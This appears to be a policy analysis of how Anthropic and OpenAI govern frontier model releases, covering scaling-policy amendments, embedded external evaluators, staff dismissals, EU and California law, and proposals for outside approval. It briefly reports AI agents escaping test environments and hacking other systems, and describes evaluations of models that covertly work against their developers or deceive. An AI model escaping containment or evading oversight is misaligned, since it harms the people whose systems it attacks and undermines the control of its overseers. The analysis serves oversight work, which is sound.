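The strongest of these commitments covers what Anthropic calls being "in the lead". It applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a model above its threshold for automated AI research and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

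Anthropic judges every part of this, including whether it has a lead. It acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its "best judgment". No outsider has to agree, and if the evidence is unclear, the commitment doesn't apply.

The required delay also ends when the lead does. If Anthropic is four months ahead and stops, its rivals catch up after about four months, and Anthropic may then proceed even if it has not contained the risk. This isn't unreasonable, because the company uses its lead to make the model safer. But if that work takes six months, the company would not have to finish it before proceeding.

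Anthropic announced in November that it had crossed the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so it may already meet the first half of the condition. The second half looks much harder to meet in such a close race.

Anthropic's commitment to match rivals' safety measures, and to delay if necessary, depends on strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will, so one careless or secretive rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four such competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the commitment would apply 41 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, it would apply about 6 percent.

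Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more than it cost the competitor, but it doesn't promise to delay while doing so. It has therefore not committed to delaying in what seems the most likely situation, where several rivals are close behind and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 clause works in the other direction by letting the company lower its requirements when a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

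If two companies both adopted this clause, the requirement to stay stronger would stop them from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other. However, the weakest rival's safeguards still determine how far a company can lower its own. If that rival blocks 20 percent of harmful requests and OpenAI blocks 90 percent, OpenAI could go down to 21 percent and still be stronger. It would also have to argue that this adds little risk, but that is easier when criminals can already use the rival's model.

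Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about those deployments' safeguards. The group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards on this basis without calling it an adjustment, so the clause's conditions would not apply. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring a public acknowledgement whenever a rival's model affected the judgement.

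### The missing standard for Critical models

OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On August 18, 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together. It gave no date or procedure for the change. Constantin reported the company's view that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing the new version while its largest planned training run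 was on hold.

The run restarted ten days later without a new framework. On September 1, OpenAI found Astra to be Critical and its safeguards sufficient, citing the existing framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors models from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have issued a new version of the framework by early December.

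Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. According to Fortune, the framework committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the threshold, but OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra. In its defence, OpenAI made no formal finding until September 1, and by then it had written and applied new security requirements, some of which it had described in August. But it published its requirements for releasing a Critical cyber model in the same post where it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, so outsiders had no chance to object to the standard before the company relied on it.

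A gap like this gives executives much the same power as amending the rule would. They can fill it once they know which model has to pass, and they don't have to justify a change to the rule.

### Honest revision or a moving threshold?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argues that a promise the company wouldn't keep does harm long before it is broken. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a long pause while its rivals continued. That pressured staff to find that models were below the threshold. He also saw no realistic way to protect the model weights against the best state hackers in time without a pause that might last years. He thought it better to admit this early than to abandon the promise at the last moment.

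The point about pressure is persuasive, because a company that distorts its findings also misleads everyone who relies on them. Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, and notes that he had been pushing for this change for about a year. But the company then revised the policy four more times in less than five months, though some of these revisions added checks and others were minor. The effort a complete rewrite took is weak evidence of how hard it is to change a definition, and changing a definition can be enough to change who must approve a decision.

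GovAI was at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive on closer study. It compares three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and added other measures. GovAI prefers the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. That temptation remains, however, because Anthropic can still use a marginal risk argument if the board and the trust agree.

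GovAI also thinks that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It expects that a Risk Report that admits high risk and defends going ahead will draw a much weaker reaction than breaking a public promise, which would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. It worries that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

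Critics who think that Anthropic moves its thresholds as its models reach them can point to the timing of several amendments:

| Amendment | Decision pending at the time | Effect on that decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, eight days later | Anthropic could meet the standard without this protection |
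| February 24, 2026: the threshold for automating entry-level AI research disappears | How to treat the successors of Claude Opus 4.6, for which a crossing had become hard to rule out | A crossing would no longer oblige Anthropic to show how it had made the risks acceptable |
| July 8, 2026: a Risk Report may describe the company's models as of up to 30 days earlier | The August Risk Report | The report covered models as of July 15 |
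| July 8, 2026: AI research doesn't cross its threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The same report's finding on AI research | Probably none, because progress was speeding up |

Some of Anthropic's reasons for its changes are good. For instance, it argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they have to apply it, so honest corrections would also tend to come when a decision is pending.

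The direction of the changes is more informative, but it is mixed. The April amendment gave the trust more power over outside review, and in November Anthropic found that it had met the research threshold it revised four months earlier. A company that only wanted to avoid its thresholds would be unlikely to do that. But none of the amendments in the table made the pending decision harder for Anthropic, and two removed a requirement that might have been difficult to meet.

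Anthropic also changed the baseline for the research threshold. In February, it asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The July baseline is the pace of progress without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace in 2018–2024 was 1, more computing power alone would have raised it to 1.2, and AI brings it to 2.1. Progress has then more than doubled by the February measure but is only 1.75 times the July baseline. The July version arguably better isolates AI's contribution, which the threshold is meant to measure, but the change means the same facts can produce a different finding.

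### Repairs

A notice period is the simplest fix. With 30 days' notice, the May 2025 amendment on insiders would have taken effect on June 13, about three weeks after Opus 4 came out. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release, or admit that it was releasing the model without meeting that standard. But executives often know months ahead that a model will be difficult to approve, and could propose the amendment earlier. The notice period should apply only to changes that loosen the rules, because a company that discovers a serious security problem should tighten its rules the same day.

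Banning amendments while any case is open would prevent a busy company from ever changing its rules. If it starts a new frontier model every three months and each takes six months from the start of training to release, two are in progress at any time. It would be more workable to judge each model by the rules in force when its training began, but apply any stricter rules immediately. Under the United States Constitution, members of Congress can similarly vote to change their salaries, but the change can't take effect until after the next House election.

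The rules should be fixed when training starts. If they were fixed only at the formal threshold finding, executives could amend them the day before. The company must still be able to fill gaps, because in the Astra case a strict freeze would have prevented OpenAI from writing the missing standard. In such a case, the board could approve the standard, and the company could publish it before judging the model against it.

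Another fix is to require a higher body's consent to any loosening of the rule. This would make the most difference at OpenAI, where the chief executive can amend the framework unless the board steps in. Anthropic's board already has to agree, so the improvement there would be to give the trust a veto too. At the very least, no company should be able to remove a body's right of consent without that body's agreement. GovAI suggests requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain ability, but that requirement would also need protection from later amendments. Even with these protections, the higher body could sincerely support a mistaken change and let it through.

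A rule that makes thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen works only if people can tell which one a change does. Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons did both. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, a weapon comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model has to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. A model that helps experts a lot without replacing them might therefore cross only the old threshold, while one that replaces the specialists for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 might cross only the new one.

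Anthropic could apply the old and new wording to the same list of past models and invented cases. Suppose that, out of 40 cases, the new wording blocks five models that the old wording would have allowed, and allows three that the old wording would have blocked. Those three make the change a loosening, even though the new wording is stricter overall. If people still disagree, Anthropic could borrow its rule on redactions and treat the change as a loosening whenever the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it is one.

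Karnofsky's objection applies to this repair too. If a company can't easily drop a commitment that turns out badly, it may not make the commitment in the first place. Suppose a new safeguard is equally likely to be worth 10 a year or to waste 15 a year. If the company must keep it for five years, the expected result is a loss of 12.5. If the company can drop a useless safeguard after one year, the expected result is a gain of 17.5, so it should try the safeguard.

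An expiry date would make such experiments possible without letting executives drop a safeguard whenever it gets in the way. The company would adopt the safeguard for a year, after which it would lapse unless the board renewed it. The company would have to set the date before anyone knew which model would be awaiting approval when the year ended. The safeguard would still apply, until release, to any model whose training had begun under it.

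## Approval and veto from outside the company

A company can protect its approval rule with notice periods and extra signatures, but its own people can remove those protections if enough of them agree. An outsider with enough power could still hold the company to the rule. Some outsiders can only see the evidence, others can also publish what they think of it, and a few can delay or forbid a model. In late 2026, the outsiders who knew most about unreleased models were evaluators, who couldn't stop one. The governments that had some power to do so usually learned about a model much later.

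### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing a final version could not have caught it. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

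Evaluators also had little freedom to publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post.

Embedded evaluators, who get employee-like access to a company, could help with both problems. Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to using them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. He wanted the evaluators to verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar promise.

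Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

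When METR assessed Anthropic's research pace, Anthropic could limit the evidence METR saw and published. Brinsa writes that from August 12 to October 29 METR could talk to researchers and see internal data, including training metrics and unreleased models' benchmark scores. This was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It kept full control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence it could publish. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

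Redactions were less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since describing how a model misbehaves doesn't help a rival much, while describing how a company sped up its research might. If so, the public will learn least about the threshold for automated AI research, where companies most need an outside check.

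### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, they have quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports.
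- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
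- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce, and each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

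Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but agrees it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

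Apollo's terms, for example, limit its conversations with OpenAI employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes some sense because an employee may be mistaken, but OpenAI has less incentive to confirm remarks that would embarrass it.

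Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Such disclosure helps if refusals are rare. If OpenAI declines one request in 20, readers will wonder about that one, but if it declines 15 for reasons of confidentiality, readers will learn very little from the refusals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. This is real progress compared with METR's terms in June, and OpenAI can no longer demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

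The most useful of Transluce's terms may be that the SSC receives its complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release but depends heavily on what OpenAI's own staff tell it, so a report that executives didn't write could help it use that power. However, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will still see those results, but its stated power covers releases, so it has no clear way to act on findings about models that are never released.

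According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. But a warning that a model is unsafe to release is much less useful after the release. OpenAI could solve this by agreeing not to release the model, or expand its internal use, until it has fixed the problem or the assessor has published.

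### Is an embedded evaluator a check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, for three reasons. METR has close social ties to AI companies and works in a research centre that also hosts some of their staff, as METR discloses. It has too few people for the job. And Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

The complaint about independence seems only partly right. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit, but METR has criticised Anthropic in public. For instance, it called the evidence in the February Risk Report inadequate, though it agreed with the report's conclusion. A harder test would come if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed.

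Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while an AI evaluator who finds a serious problem today can't order anyone to fix it. Even legal powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

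Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute. A company could go further and tie each claim to a decision. For example, it could commit not to restart a paused run while an evaluator disputed the claim that the monitoring worked. The evaluator would then have a limited power to delay the run, without needing to judge whether the whole run was worth its risks.

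### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has a separate procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports. Review is compulsory for heavily redacted reports on models above the research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can also request a review of all or part of any report, and can choose whether that review is public or private.

Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, but the LTBT must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including an understanding of how such tests can mislead. Their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. Individual reviewers can't have relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic. Friendships and shared offices don't disqualify anyone, so the ties that worry Gyges would probably be acceptable.

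Reviewers see much more than the public does, because Anthropic removes only what it must for legal reasons. They assess Anthropic's reasoning and conclusions, and whether its public redactions are justified. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Outside reviewers can comment on the report, but Anthropic doesn't need their consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the reviewers comment. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the LTBT, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the board and the LTBT first see the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before those two bodies consider the report, and may require this later. That order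 would be far better when a marginal risk argument plays a major role, because in those cases the board and the LTBT have a decision to make and could use the reviewers' advice.

Outside review might be compulsory for Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by February 2027, because the company found in November that it had met the research threshold. But the rule applies to a report that covers a *model* above the threshold. Anthropic based its finding on future models and its overall rate of progress, so it could argue that no model in the report had crossed the threshold. The LTBT can avoid this dispute by requesting a review.

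### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who may be afraid to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

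The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know, and outsiders don't have the evidence to judge what happened. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. People who can't tell which conversations might get them fired will probably avoid the evaluators altogether.

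The pre-approved list that came five weeks later makes things clearer for the employees on it but gives everyone else another reason to keep quiet, and one of them may well be the person who has noticed a problem. It would be safer to let any employee tell an embedded evaluator anything relevant to safety, and make the evaluator responsible for keeping company secrets. A law could protect such conversations too. California's SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or particular people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator like METR.

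### What the law requires

No law discussed here requires a developer to get a government's consent before it trains, uses or releases a frontier model. The laws mostly require companies to assess the risks themselves and tell someone about them.

| | Before training | Internal use | Release | Consent in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass a set amount of computing power | Disputed, because of an exemption for research | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | No |
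| EU code of practice, which companies can choose to sign | Adopt a safety framework | Go ahead with development or use only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Explain how the company reviews the risks, and regularly send the state a summary of them | Publish a report on the model by the day of release | No |

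New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, or 24 hours there if lives are in imminent danger. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the developer would have judged that risk itself, and the state could have challenged its judgement only afterwards.

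The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary pledges. Anthropic describes one as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November pilot as meeting its commitments under the Accord. A promise to work with evaluators doesn't give them a say in whether a company trains, uses or releases a model.

The EU's duty to notify depends on the computing power used in training, not on what the finished model can do. The developer knows how much it plans to use, so it knows before training whether the duty applies. This is a version of the ceiling rule, and a legislator could attach a consent requirement to the same trigger without making it circular. But computing power is a rough proxy for danger, so the consent requirement would delay some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

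Governments do have power after a release. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its reported third-quarter level of $16.8 billion for a year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter.

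| Outside body | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and staff, though Anthropic can refuse a request | Publish conclusions, with Anthropic's redactions to the evidence |
| OpenAI's assessors | What OpenAI agrees to for each project | Publish, with redactions; Transluce can also appeal to the SSC |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The almost unredacted report | Publish comments |
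| California | Published reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Seek fines, but not hold back a model |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if it demands access | Fine a developer, or restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

### The European investigations

The Commission may soon test how far its powers reach. On December 4, 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contained and tested their models.

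Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption exists so that scientists don't need to follow product rules in the laboratory. But if it covers everything a company does before release, the Act doesn't apply to a dangerous model during training, and may never apply to one that the company keeps for itself.

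The Act's exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An attack on another company's servers happens in the real world, but nobody intended these agents to hack anyone, so the exclusion may not apply. On a literal reading, a company that plans a careful trial outside the laboratory could have more duties than one whose model escapes by accident. That would be a strange result, and the Commission could reasonably argue that an experiment stops being internal research once it damages someone else's computers. It could also point to the code of practice, whose signatories agreed to assess risks during development.

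Under either reading, the Commission would be deciding how to respond to hacks that happened months earlier. It can punish a company for poor containment, which might make others more careful, but that is different from approving a training run beforehand.

### The companies' own proposals

Both companies have proposed stronger outside checks. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would regulate the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

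Each of these needs someone to make a finding. A company can assess its own risks, as it already does under SB 53, and auditors or embedded evaluators can check whether the assessment is sound. A speed limit is harder to apply because someone has to measure how fast a company is progressing and how much of that is due to AI. METR's best estimates of Anthropic's pace varied widely even with access to internal data. If the company measured its own pace, it would decide whether the limit applied. Pacing the whole frontier would require someone with access to internal data from several companies at once.

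In September, Amodei described pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming this. If a company has to wait for that confirmation before training its next model, the evaluator has a right of consent. If the evaluator reports afterwards, it can only comment, as METR does now.

Under OpenAI's November 30 proposal for shared safety thresholds, someone would have to decide whether a developer has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders could decide the first fairly easily if the thresholds used pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist favours. They could run the model on text it had never seen and correct for differences in how companies split text into tokens. But loss misses much of the ability that models gain from reinforcement learning. Thresholds based on dangerous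 abilities would catch more of it, but they would also bring back the arguments over what a company can rule out.

Deciding whether safeguards are adequate will always take judgement, and the developers shouldn't judge one another. Each would gain by making the others wait, or they might all agree to be lenient. A regulator, or a joint body with its own staff and secure funding, would have less reason to do either.

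According to Anthropic's scaling policy, the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate. This would take both decisions away from Anthropic's executives, but the policy only recommends such a system, and the executives keep the final say until someone creates it.

### Should an outsider have to consent?

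An outside approver is valuable mainly because it doesn't profit from the release and can count the harm to everyone else. It could be useful even if it knew much less than the company. Suppose executives stop 60 percent of the releases they should stop. An outsider who would stop only 30 percent, but whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, reduces the share of bad releases that get through from 40 percent to 28 percent (0.4 × 0.7).

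This works only if the executives stay as careful as before. Suppose they start to assume the outsider will catch their mistakes, and stop only 40 percent of bad releases themselves. Then 42 percent get through (0.6 × 0.7), which is slightly worse than having no outsider. The company should therefore have to sign its own safety case first and remain liable for it after the approval.

An outside approver can also treat rivals equally. If a company is three months ahead and waits two months for approval that its rival doesn't need, its lead shrinks to one month. If both have to wait, the lead stays at three months, so the leading company has much less reason to cut the wait short. But a developer in a country where the rule doesn't apply still gains two months on both of them.

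An evaluator who works with several companies can provide some of this benefit without a law. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards depends on strong evidence about those safeguards. METR could help supply that evidence if each company let it share its conclusions with the other. But METR would hold the secrets of two competitors, so one leak could end the arrangement.

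Few people have the expertise to do this work. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, and a team working at that pace could finish four or five a year. If five companies each trained four frontier models a year, an approver would need five teams to assess them all. Many qualified people already work for the companies, which can pay far more than a government.

An approver without enough experts tends to let the company assess its own product. Airlines couldn't fly the Boeing 737 MAX until the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified it, but the agency delegated much of that work to Boeing employees and relied on the company for much of its information about the aircraft. In 2017 it approved the plane without fully understanding a flight control system that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

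Waiting for outside approval can also do harm. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, by which time an AI company may have trained two or three more models. A delay could leave software open to attack if the model would have helped defenders repair it. This seems a good reason to require outside consent for only a few steps, and to let the approver allow limited use by trusted defenders while it reviews other uses.

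Secrecy is harder to fix because an approver has to see details of training methods and security that would be dangerous or valuable in other hands, so it can't publish all its reasons. The public would then have to trust the approver as it now has to trust METR. The approver could at least publish its members' qualifications, its standards and its decisions, which the US review group for dangerous pathogen research mostly failed to do. The approver could publish its detailed reasons once the methods were out of date.

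Some people who otherwise favour a regulator worry that it would come under political pressure. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the Food and Drug Administration, which had concluded that an emergency contraceptive was safe to sell to people of all ages without a prescription. A federal judge later called the decision politically motivated. The temptation to interfere is greater with AI, because a government may want the strongest models for its own military or intelligence agencies. It could press the approver to accept a dangerous model, or to hold back a company that had criticised the government.

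Fixed terms for the approver's members, written reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal to a court would make such pressure harder to apply. A deadline would also help, because officials could otherwise punish a company by never answering. But the law must then specify what happens if the approver misses the deadline. By keeping the approver short of staff, a government could get a model released if silence counts as approval, or hold it back if silence counts as refusal. One solution is to let an independent court extend the deadline when the approver shows that it needs more time, and to keep the model on hold until the court rules.
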